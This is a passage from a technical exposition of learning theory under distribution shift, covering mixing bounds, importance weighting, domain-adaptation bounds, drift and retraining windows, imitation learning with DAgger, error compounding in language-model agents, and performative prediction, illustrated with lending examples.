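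### Limiting the possible targets

Hanneke and Wang also limit the class of possible targets, but they study online learning. In the basic version of their theory, some function in a known class must fit every finite stretch of the answers. They found which classes make every data source learnable online.

Their criterion can be described as a game. An opponent asks the learner for one answer, then for a batch of two, then three, and so on, choosing each batch after seeing the correct answers to the last. The opponent can continue as long as every possible pattern of answers to the next batch is still consistent with some function in the class. If the opponent can plan a game that never ends, there is a source on which every online rule fails; otherwise, every source is learnable.

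Income cut-offs pass this test. No cut-off accepts the lower of two incomes and rejects the higher, so the game can't get past the first batch of two. This is consistent with Lu's result that Nature can force any number of errors when the cut-off can be any real number, because Hanneke and Wang first ask whether each source has a rule that suits it, and such a rule may use knowledge of the source. If the learner knows the order in which a million incomes will arrive, it needs to consider only the 1,000,001 ways a cut-off can divide them. The halving algorithm then makes at most 19 errors.

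No single rule handles cut-offs on every source, because an opponent who knows the rule can use Nature's strategy to keep the error rate from going to zero. If every source is learnable for a class, one rule can handle them all only if the opponent's game must also end when every batch contains a single question. Hanneke and Wang prove that the same criteria apply when no function in the class fits the answers perfectly. Success then requires the average regret, instead of the average loss, to go to zero or below.

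### How much evidence dependent data provide

Stationarity and ergodicity guarantee very little for a predictor frozen after a finite amount of training. Suppose the economy has only a 0.1% chance of switching between boom and slump each month. The source is ergodic, but about 89% of ten-year records contain no switch. The chance of switching could be even smaller, so no error bound that depends only on the length of the record can hold for every ergodic source.

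Useful bounds need a mixing condition, which limits how slowly the influence of the past fades. One way to express the cost of dependence is the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise average. Suppose each example has variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between examples $d$ steps apart is $\rho^d$. Adding up the covariances of all pairs gives, for a long record,

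$$\text{Var}(\text{average})\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+2\rho+2\rho^2+\cdots\big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

so the effective sample size is about $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. With a 5% chance of switching each month, $\rho$ is 0.9, and 19 months of records are worth about one independent month. Ten years are worth about six.

The frozen model from the earlier example errs on 5% of applicants in a boom and 20% in a slump. Over the long run the economy spends half its time in each state, so the model's risk is 12.5%. Its average error over a single decade has a standard deviation of about 3 points, because some decades contain more slump months than others. If a million loans from one decade were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of only 0.14 points. More loans from the same decade would not reduce the 3-point standard deviation, and halving it would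 take about forty years of records.

The model's future performance is just as variable. Its error rate in the decade after freezing will typically differ from its error rate in the test decade by about 4 points, in either direction, even though the source hasn't changed. A lender could easily mistake this difference for drift.

Theorists often use Yu's blocking technique to turn a mixing condition into a guarantee. They divide the record into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of $a$ examples each, so that $n=2\mu a$, and first consider the odd-numbered blocks. These are nearly independent because a whole block separates each from the next. The coefficient $\beta_a$ measures how much, on average, knowledge of the past can still change the probability of any event at least $a$ steps ahead. Treating the $\mu$ odd-numbered blocks as fully independent adds at most $(\mu-1)\beta_a$ to the chance that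 the guarantee fails.

Hoeffding's inequality now applies to the averages of these blocks, and the same reasoning covers the even-numbered ones. The overall average can be off by $t$ only if the average over one of the two sets is off by at least $t$. For a predictor chosen in advance, this gives

$$P\big(|\hat R-R|\ge t\big)\le 4e^{-2\mu t^2}+2(\mu-1)\beta_a.$$

In the exponent, the number of blocks $\mu$ has replaced the number of examples $n$. Longer blocks reduce $\beta_a$ but leave fewer of them.

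In the boom-and-slump economy, $\beta_a$ is $0.9^a/2$. Suppose the lender has a century of monthly error rates, all between 5% and 20%. Blocks of 60 months give $\mu=10$ and a margin of about 7 points at 95% confidence. Using the effective sample size instead would give a margin of about 2 points, so blocking is conservative. With only ten years of records, blocking gives no guarantee.

Both calculations take the 5% chance of switching as given. A lender would have to estimate it, and ten years of records contain only about six switches.

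## How much accuracy can a change in the data cost?

A mixing source keeps returning to the same states, so a long enough record covers them all. But if the distribution changes to one the record doesn't represent, averaging over past data can't remove the difference. A developer then needs to know how much a given change can raise a frozen predictor's risk.

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data and $Q$ the distribution in later use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

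$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

If 10% of applicants used to be under 25 and 16% are now, the distance is at least 0.06.

For a yes-or-no prediction, "the predictor is wrong" is itself an event, so its probability can't change by more than this distance. The same limit holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The expected value of such a loss is the chance that it exceeds $u$, averaged over all levels $u$ from 0 to 1, so

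$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\int_0^1\big[Q(\ell>u)-P(\ell>u)\big]\,du\le\text{TV}(P,Q).$$

The distance over a year is at most the sum of the monthly distances. If each monthly distance is at most 0.005, the error rate rises by at most 6 percentage points in a year. A lender whose model misjudged 7.5% of applicants at first can expect an error rate of at most 13.5% after a year and 37.5% after five. After 185 months the limit reaches 100% and is no longer informative, since no error rate can exceed that. The limit holds whatever causes the data to change, including the predictor's own decisions.

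A frozen predictor can also fall behind what a new one could achieve. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the bound that counts the distance twice. After a year, the lender's model, originally the best in its class, may have become 6 points worse while another became 6 points better, so it could be 12 points behind the best model available.

### Why the bound is often too loose to plan by

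The bound assumes the worst case, in which probability moves from inputs the predictor always gets right to inputs it always gets wrong. Suppose instead that a lender's model misjudges 2% of existing customers and 20% of new ones, and that existing customers make up 90% of the training data. Its error rate is

$$0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.20=0.038.$$

The lender then starts advertising online, and the shares reverse. If nothing changes within either group, this is covariate shift, and the error rate becomes

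$$0.1\times0.02+0.9\times0.20=0.182.$$

The model now makes almost five times as many errors. But the total variation distance is 0.8, so the bound allows an error rate as high as 83.8%. The actual increase is the distance multiplied by the gap between the two groups' error rates, $0.8\times0.18=0.144$. A lender who knows the error rate for each group can calculate this increase in advance for any mix of customers.

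The distance can also be large when nothing relevant has changed. If each application includes its full date, the distance between last year's applications and this year's is 1, even if the model doesn't use the date, because no date appears in both years. Small changes also add up across many inputs. With 400 independent yes-or-no facts, each true of 50% of applicants one year and 60% the next, the distance is about 0.96.

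It is also hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) that finite samples from arbitrary distributions can't give an accurate estimate of it. For example, two samples of incomes recorded to the cent may share almost no values even if they come from the same distribution. A limit such as 0.005 a month is therefore usually an assumption about the market that the lender can't confirm from its records.

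### Importance weighting and its price

In the two-group example, the lender can estimate the new error rate from its old test data. It weights each old example by how much more common that kind of input has become,

$$w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Existing customers get a weight of $0.1/0.9=1/9$ and new ones a weight of $0.9/0.1=9$. Suppose the test set has 10,000 examples, with 180 errors among 9,000 existing customers and 200 among 1,000 new ones. The weighted errors add up to $180/9+200\times9=1{,}820$, which gives the correct rate of 18.2%. This method, importance weighting, works under covariate shift because the weights cancel the old frequencies:

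$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\ell\big]=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x)=R_Q(f).$$

The lender can also refit the model on the weighted examples, as in the earlier case of the self-employed applicants.

The price is a less precise estimate. New customers now carry 90% of the weight, but there are only 1,000 of them in the data. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

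$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}000\times(1/9)^2+1{,}000\times9^2}\approx1{,}230.$$

So the 10,000 old examples are worth roughly as much as 1,230 from the new mix of customers. The loss depends on the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$, which is 8.1 here. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove that if no weight exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

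$$R_Q(f)\le\hat R_w(f)+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R_w$ is the weighted test error. In this case the margin is 7.2 points at 95% confidence. Without any shift, the same formula would give 2.5. Developers who have to learn the weights from data can therefore benefit from keeping the second moment small, and *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) penalises large values of it for this reason.

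Importance weighting breaks down as a group's share of the training data approaches zero. If new customers had been only 0.1% of the training data, each would need a weight of 900, and the 10,000 examples would be about as informative as 12. If the data included no new customers, there would be none to weight. Cortes and colleagues mention credit as a practical example. If a lender rejected every applicant of some type, it could not learn whether those applicants would have repaid by reweighting the others.

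Sparse data can be almost as bad as none. In one experiment, the training data and the later data each came from two bell-shaped clusters, one of them shared. When the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the later ones, importance weighting succeeded fairly quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error rate was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples, because a few extreme points received enormous weights and largely determined which predictor was chosen. For two single bell curves, the second moment of the weights is finite only if the training curve is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the later one.

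### A bound that depends on the class of predictors

Total variation distance counts every change in the data, including changes in dates that no model uses. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues replace it with a divergence that counts only changes relevant to the class of predictors $H$. For any two predictors in the class, they consider how often the two disagree, and define

$$d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|P(h\ne h')-Q(h\ne h')\big|.$$

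This uses only the inputs. Their bound for any predictor $f$ in the class is

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big].$$

The source error $R_P(f)$ is the predictor's risk on the training distribution, which a held-out test can estimate.

The divergence term is the largest change in how often any two predictors in the class disagree. For example, if each predictor uses an income cut-off, two predictors disagree about applicants whose incomes fall between their cut-offs. Suppose the share of applicants earning $40,000 to $60,000 rises from 30% to 38%, and no other income band changes by more. The divergence term is then 8 percentage points. Changes in the application dates don't add to it, because the predictors use only income.

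The best joint error, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new data that a single predictor can achieve. It is large if no cut-off suits both periods, as after a severe concept shift. If the best single cut-off misclassifies 7% of old applicants and 8% of new ones, $\lambda$ is 15 points. For a frozen cut-off with a source error of 7.5%, the bound is $7.5+8+15=30.5\%$.

The proof compares $f$ with the best compromise $h^*$. On the new data, $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. The rate of disagreement is at most half the divergence higher than on the old data, where the two can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Therefore

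$$R_Q(f)\le R_Q(h^*)+Q(f\ne h^*)\le R_Q(h^*)+P(f\ne h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}\le R_P(f)+\lambda+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}.$$

This bound can be loose even when the data does not change. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, $\lambda$ is twice the lowest risk in the class, so the bound for the best predictor is three times its actual risk. The bound is most useful when some predictor is nearly perfect in both periods.

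A developer can estimate the divergence without knowing the correct answers for new inputs, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence. But the estimate needs a great deal of data. Even with 100,000 unlabelled examples from each period, the published allowance for sampling error alone is about 21 points for a linear predictor with ten input variables.

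The bound can be even less useful for neural networks. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that if the class is flexible enough to separate old inputs from new ones perfectly, the divergence takes its largest value and the bound guarantees nothing. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated the whole bound. Most of the bounds contain a term like $\lambda$, which can't be calculated without answers from the new distribution.

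Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four upper bounds on the error of networks that classify digits and X-rays. The conditions were favourable, with covariate shift and training data for every kind of later input, but all four bounds initially exceeded 100%. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose a reference network close to the final one, which reduces the allowance for sampling error. Among the bounds that don't require correct answers for the later inputs, a version of importance weighting gave the tightest.

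Rosenfeld and Garg get a tighter bound by comparing the frozen model only with alternatives that fit the old data. They train a "critic", a simple classifier built on the network's own features, to agree with the model on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. Suppose the model has a 7.5% test error, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of old inputs and 20% of new ones. The 15-point difference estimates how much worse the model could have become. With 10,000 examples from each period, sampling error adds 2.7 points at 95% confidence, so the bound on the model's error on new data is 25.2%.

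This bound held in almost all of the tests on image data, including shifts that reduced accuracy by up to 70%. But it assumes that the true answers don't diverge from the model's predictions by more than the critic's answers do. Apart from sampling error, that assumption is equivalent to the bound itself.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, as when good risks become bad and bad ones become good, so the inputs alone cannot reveal the change in accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that without further assumptions, a method can determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if the old data and new inputs together determine the correct answers. They also show that a method that works under covariate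 shift can fail under label shift, and vice versa, even when the available data are identical.

At the original default rate of 10%, the model that flags 70% of defaulters and 20% of repayers flags 25% of applicants. Of those it flags, 28% default, compared with 4% of the rest. If the flagged share rises to 30%, label shift implies a default rate of 20%, as calculated earlier. Covariate shift implies a rate of only $0.3\times0.28+0.7\times0.04=11.2\%$, if the flagged and unflagged groups each default as often as before. To choose between these estimates, the lender has to know why the flagged share rose, because the applications are consistent with either explanation.

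Knowing that the shift is covariate shift may not be enough to guarantee accuracy. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the training inputs and later inputs alternate along a line. In a lending version, every income in the training data might be an odd number of dollars and every later income an even number. All the odd-dollar borrowers defaulted, and all the even-dollar ones will repay. The correct answer for each income has not changed, so this is covariate shift, and every income band has nearly the same share of applicants as before. Yet a cut-off that fits the old data predicts default for everyone and is always wrong on the new data.

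The example is artificial, but it leads to a general result. Before any new answers arrive, "even-dollar borrowers repay" and "even-dollar borrowers default" fit the data equally well. Any predictor's error rates under these two possibilities add to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. The theorems show that under covariate shift, neither a small divergence nor a small best joint error is enough on its own to guarantee success. A learner needs both to be small, and it can't check the joint error without new answers.

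Importance weighting can even make a good predictor worse. Suppose applicants' incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, and the correct answer is "yes" below $70,000, "no" from there to $90,000, and "yes" above that. The learner must choose a single cut-off and answer "yes" below it and "no" above. The best choice is $70,000, which is wrong only for the top 10%. If all later applicants come from that top 10%, the frozen cut-off is wrong for every one of them, while a learner that reweights its data answers "yes" for everyone and makes no errors.

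But if the correct answer for the top 10% has changed to "no", the frozen cut-off is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. The old data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to decide whether to reweight.

Developers can still make useful estimates of accuracy, though these will be wrong under some shifts. Garg and colleagues set a threshold on a model's confidence so that the share of held-out examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If 92.5% of held-out examples are above the threshold but only 85% of new inputs are, they estimate the new error rate at 15%. Across a range of image and language datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it depends only on the inputs, so if good risks become bad and bad risks become good, its estimate of the error rate stays at 7.5%.

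### Gradual drift, with and without retraining

A learner that keeps receiving answers can limit the damage by retraining on recent examples. It has to decide how many to use, because a short window gives too little data and a long one includes data that are out of date. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, set out the standard calculation. For a class of VC dimension $\nu$, a window of $r$ examples, and a distribution that moves by at most $\Delta$ in total variation distance per example, the error from these two sources is of order

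$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}}+r\Delta.$$

The sum is smallest when $r$ is of order $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, and its value is then of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$. According to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), Long proved this upper limit in 1998, and Barve and Long had already shown that no method can improve on its order in general.

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 answered applications a month and the distribution moves by 0.005 a month, so that $\Delta=0.000005$. A linear model with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11. If we take the unstated constants as 1, the best window is about 4,800 applications, or just under five months, and the bound on the error from the two sources is about 7.2 points. It stays there as long as the lender keeps retraining. If the lender freezes the model instead, the bound rises by half a point each month, to 13.2 points after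 a year and 37.2 after five years.

Late answers reduce this advantage. If it takes two years to learn whether a loan is good, even the newest example with a known outcome is 24 months old, which adds 12 points to the retrained model's bound. Drift must also be eight times slower to halve the error.

The best possible error is smaller if some predictor in the class is perfect at every step, even if it isn't always the same one. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, report that this error is then of order $\sqrt{\nu\Delta}$, so drift that is four times slower halves the error. They prove that the same rate holds, apart from logarithmic factors, when answers are flipped at random, as long as each answer's chance of being flipped stays well below one half.

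However, the method that achieves this rate can take exponential time. For linear predictors whose inputs all lie some distance from the dividing line, Ma and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose error above the noise level grows with $\Delta^{1/3}$, and they provide evidence that no fast algorithm can do better. Their algorithm freezes its predictor for a block of steps while it collects answers, then retrains. It reaches what seems to be the best rate for a fast algorithm despite this temporary freezing.

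Mazzetto and Upfal found an algorithm that chooses the window without knowing the drift rate, which these calculations seem to require. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window as long as the shorter and longer windows give similar estimates for every predictor in the class. It stops when the estimates differ by a large amount, which indicates that the older half is out of date. Its error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. The algorithm still needs recent answers, so it can't help a predictor that is already frozen.

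A learner doesn't have to treat all the examples in a window equally. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, weight past periods by how well they predict later ones. They go through the record and find the weights for which averages over earlier periods, such as average income, best match the averages of the period that follows. In their model, many small random changes push the distribution away from a common parent, and the pattern of these changes is stationary. Three common practices turn out to be special cases:

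- Pooling all periods is best when sampling error is much larger than the changes between periods.
- Relying mainly on the latest period is best when the changes are larger and each period depends directly on the one before.
- Weights that decline exponentially with age are best for a slightly more complicated pattern of dependence.

Their method outperformed standard weightings in predicting stock market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides.

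Jeong and colleagues predict only one period ahead, but extending their formula shows that the best training data depend on how long the predictor will stay frozen. Suppose the correlation between the changes in neighbouring periods is 0.7, each period has plenty of data, and the typical squared distance from the parent distribution is $\sigma^2$. A predictor trained on the latest period alone has a mismatch of $2\sigma^2(1-0.7^h)$ after $h$ periods, which is $0.6\sigma^2$ in the next period and approaches $2\sigma^2$ as $h$ grows. Pooling a long history gives a mismatch of about $\sigma^2$ in every future period, so it is better from the second period onwards.

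The mismatch levels off because this model assumes that the distribution always stays near its parent. The model is meant for the changes that remain after a developer has accounted for predictable trends. If the distribution keeps moving away, as the total variation bound allows, the loss can keep growing.

### Sensitivity to the inputs that drift

How much a frozen model suffers from drift also depends on how strongly it responds to the inputs that are changing. If incomes rise steadily, a model that ignores income will give the same scores as before. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, turns this into a bound on how much the model's risk $r(t)$ varies over a period of use of length $T$:

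$$\text{Var}(r)\le\frac{\beta^2T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T\mathbb{E}\big[\|J_f(X_t)\,\dot X_t\|^2\big]\,dt.$$

Here $\dot X_t$ is how fast the inputs change, and $J_f$ measures how much the model's score responds to each input. Their product is how fast drift moves the score. The constant $\beta$ limits how strongly the expected loss responds to the score.

Suppose applicants' incomes rise by $2,000 a year and the model's score moves by 0.015 for every $1,000, so the score moves by 0.03 a year. With $\beta=1$, the standard deviation of the risk over five years is at most $5\times0.03/\pi$, or 4.8 percentage points. If the risk rose by 3 points every year, its standard deviation would be 4.3 points, so the bound can be fairly tight. The bound limits only how much the risk varies, so a model that is wrong 40% of the time throughout also satisfies it.

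The basic bound also requires the loss to change only through the score, which covariate shift doesn't guarantee. If applicants' incomes shift towards levels at which default is more common, a constant prediction becomes less accurate even though the model and the answer to each input stay the same. Landers adds a second term for this effect. Making the model less sensitive can reduce only the first term. In all 400 simulated runs where the chance of each answer depended on the drifting input, the basic bound failed and the extended one held.

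Landers also tested the idea on chemical sensors that aged over three years. Networks trained on early readings had to identify five gases from later readings without retraining. Standard networks averaged 57.6% accuracy, and networks trained to be less sensitive in the directions of earlier drift averaged 68.0%. Reducing sensitivity equally in all directions made the loss vary far less over time than either method, but average accuracy fell to 50.3%.

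## What if the predictor's own outputs change the data it meets?

Most of the shifts so far have come from outside the predictor, such as rising incomes or a new advertising campaign, but a predictor can also cause a shift itself. If it steers a car, its output affects what the camera shows a second later. Even on the same road, a car that drifts towards the verge produces pictures that a good driver's car never would.

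### How one mistake leads to more

In imitation learning, a developer trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions, producing a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the recorded states and actions as ordinary training examples. These examples cover only the states the expert reached, but the deployed policy encounters the states that its own actions lead to. This is a form of covariate shift because the mix of states changes while the action the expert would take in each state stays the same.

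Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step can cost at most 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's states. Until its first mistake the policy follows the expert's path, so the chance that it ever leaves that path is at most $\epsilon T$. After that it may do badly at every remaining step, at a cost of at most $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

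$$\epsilon T\times T=\epsilon T^2.$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, this is 10. If mistakes did not compound, the extra cost would be only $\epsilon T=0.1$.

The bound is a little high, because a mistake halfway through can affect only the 50 remaining steps. But the number of mistakes can still grow quadratically with $T$. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It is trained with the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous guess. One wrong guess can then make all the later ones wrong until another mistake reverses it. With the same $\epsilon$ and $T$, the program makes about 4.7 mistakes on average.

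More demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. Adding more laps didn't make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., their program often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back. Importance weighting can't fix this, because the demonstrations contain no examples of being stuck that could be given more weight.

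### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer starts with a cloned policy and lets it act. For each state the policy reached, the expert records the action they would have taken there. The developer adds these labeled states to the dataset, retrains on all the data collected, and repeats. In the racing game, after 15 rounds of one lap each, the policy never fell off the track.

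Now let $\epsilon$ be the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree at that step, so the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. If $u$ is 5, the bound in the earlier example falls from 10 to 0.5. But if the kart can fall off the track and nobody puts it back, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to 10.

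DAgger also has to make $\epsilon$ small, which is difficult because the states in each round depend on the current policy. The proof uses a regret bound because such bounds hold for any sequence of data. Over enough rounds, the policies' average loss on their own states approaches that of the best single policy on all the states collected. At least one of the policies must do as well as this average, and the developer can freeze that one. The guarantee is weak if no available policy can copy the expert in all those states.

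DAgger therefore trains the policy online and then freezes it. The expert has to keep answering new queries during training, but the frozen policy can run without the expert as long as its environment stays the same.

### When offline imitation is enough

The bound $\epsilon T^2$ applies to a given error rate $\epsilon$. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study how many demonstrations a learner needs, and find that offline imitation often does much better than the bound.

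A simple case shows why. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner chooses among $N$ fixed policies, one of which is the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction $q$ of runs will match all $n$ recorded runs with probability at most $(1-q)^n\le e^{-qn}$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that matches all the records has

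$$q\le\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 policies and 9,900 recorded runs, $q$ is at most about 0.001 at 95% confidence, meaning that at most about one run in a thousand contains any mistake. A departure adds at most 100 to the cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 0.1. The older analysis would use the same records to bound the error rate per step at 0.001. That bound allows for a mistake in one run out of ten, and so for an extra cost of 10.

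Foster and colleagues prove a more general result using log-loss. They show that without further assumptions about the class of policies, consulting the expert online can't improve on it. But the class must contain the expert's policy, and the same policy must apply at every step. The quadratic growth returns if each step has its own policy, because there is more to learn, and it can return if the expert acts partly at random. The kart program was a simple linear controller, which probably couldn't copy a human player exactly, so its failure is consistent with their result.

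The counting argument also requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly in most runs. That is possible for chess moves or words, but the learner's steering angle will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps.

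This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push quickly dies away. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which one it is in. Each expert's actions keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't copy the expert. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

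Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this growth. A policy can commit to several actions at a time without observing the new state, or choose its actions with a more complex kind of randomness. Demonstrations that vary enough to cover the states around the expert's usual path also help. If the system is unstable, though, demonstrations alone may not be enough for any method. These results describe worst cases. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, which used a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the shortfall as a share of the total reward didn't grow with the length of the run.

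### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model picks each piece of text from a finite list, so the result for continuous actions doesn't apply directly. But the model reads its own earlier output, including any mistakes, before it writes more.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below even within 15 turns.

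Accuracy on each turn declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't caused by wrong totals being carried forward. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones of their own. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models became less accurate as the history contained more wrong answers, and this happened to larger models too. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to produce likely continuations tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

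The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Hiding all but the latest turns helped other models, but only because the task requires nothing except the last total.

In more realistic tasks, the effect of past mistakes is harder to separate from the difficulty of the task. Wang, An and colleagues studied this effect in *The Cost of Failure* (2026) using ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a model does chores by typing commands. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without a failed command and in 8.2% of runs with at least one. Much of this gap may exist because harder chores cause more failed commands. To isolate the effect of failed commands, the researchers paused runs and added one to three of them to the history, without changing the household or the number of moves left. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage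 points. Adding neutral text of the same length also lowered success, so the failed commands themselves accounted for only 1.9 to 3.8 points of the drop.

Copying may be part of the problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail. The paper attributed 83% of this effect to the command's text being in the history.

Deleting the failures from the history raised success in ALFWorld, where a failed command can leave the household unchanged. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that had already changed something. In its test, one model had entered a wrong value and another took over. With a truthful note about the mistake, the second model got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting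 the history as if the first model had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the history no longer matched the world.

A history of mistakes can also be useful. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered without help from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of those of the same type as the first.

Some developers have adapted DAgger to language models. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that a smaller model's histories drift further from an expert model's as a programming task goes on. They let the smaller model begin each task, switched to the expert at a random point, and trained the smaller model on the expert's part. It then solved 13–14% more tasks than a model trained by plain imitation. Li, Qiang and colleagues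 (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, had a teacher model label every turn, whichever model had acted. Their eight-billion-parameter student fixed 29.8% of the software bugs in a standard test, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the teacher has to be able to recover from the student's mistakes, which DAgger also assumes.

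### Predictions that people react to

A predictor that takes no actions can still change its data if people act on its predictions. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on the data that this one produces:

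$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

A lending version of one of their examples shows how retraining can reach such a point. Suppose 70% of a risky group default before the lender uses any model. Once the lender uses one, higher interest rates push the default rate above 70% by a fifth of the difference between the predicted rate and 50%. A model trained on the old data predicts 70%, so the actual default rate becomes 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which pushes the actual rate to 74.8%. Further rounds approach 75%, where the prediction and the actual rate agree.

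No other model does better on the data that the stable model produces, but another model may have a lower risk on its own data. Under squared loss, a model that predicts an 83% chance of default would do slightly better here, even though only 77% of borrowers would then default. Its risk is lower because outcomes are easier to predict when more borrowers default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if people's reactions are weak enough. Let $s$ limit how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in the parameters. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let $\beta$ limit how fast its slope changes with the data and the parameters. The condition is

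$$s<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $s\beta/\gamma$. In the lending example, the distance falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

In this framework, deploying a fixed model shifts the data once, and all later data come from the same new distribution. If the lender freezes the model that predicts 70%, that model will underestimate defaults by four points for as long as it is in use, but the error won't grow. Only records from after the launch can reveal the error. If the lender freezes the stable model instead, retraining would return the same model until something else changes. In practice, people may react gradually, so the shift can take time to appear.

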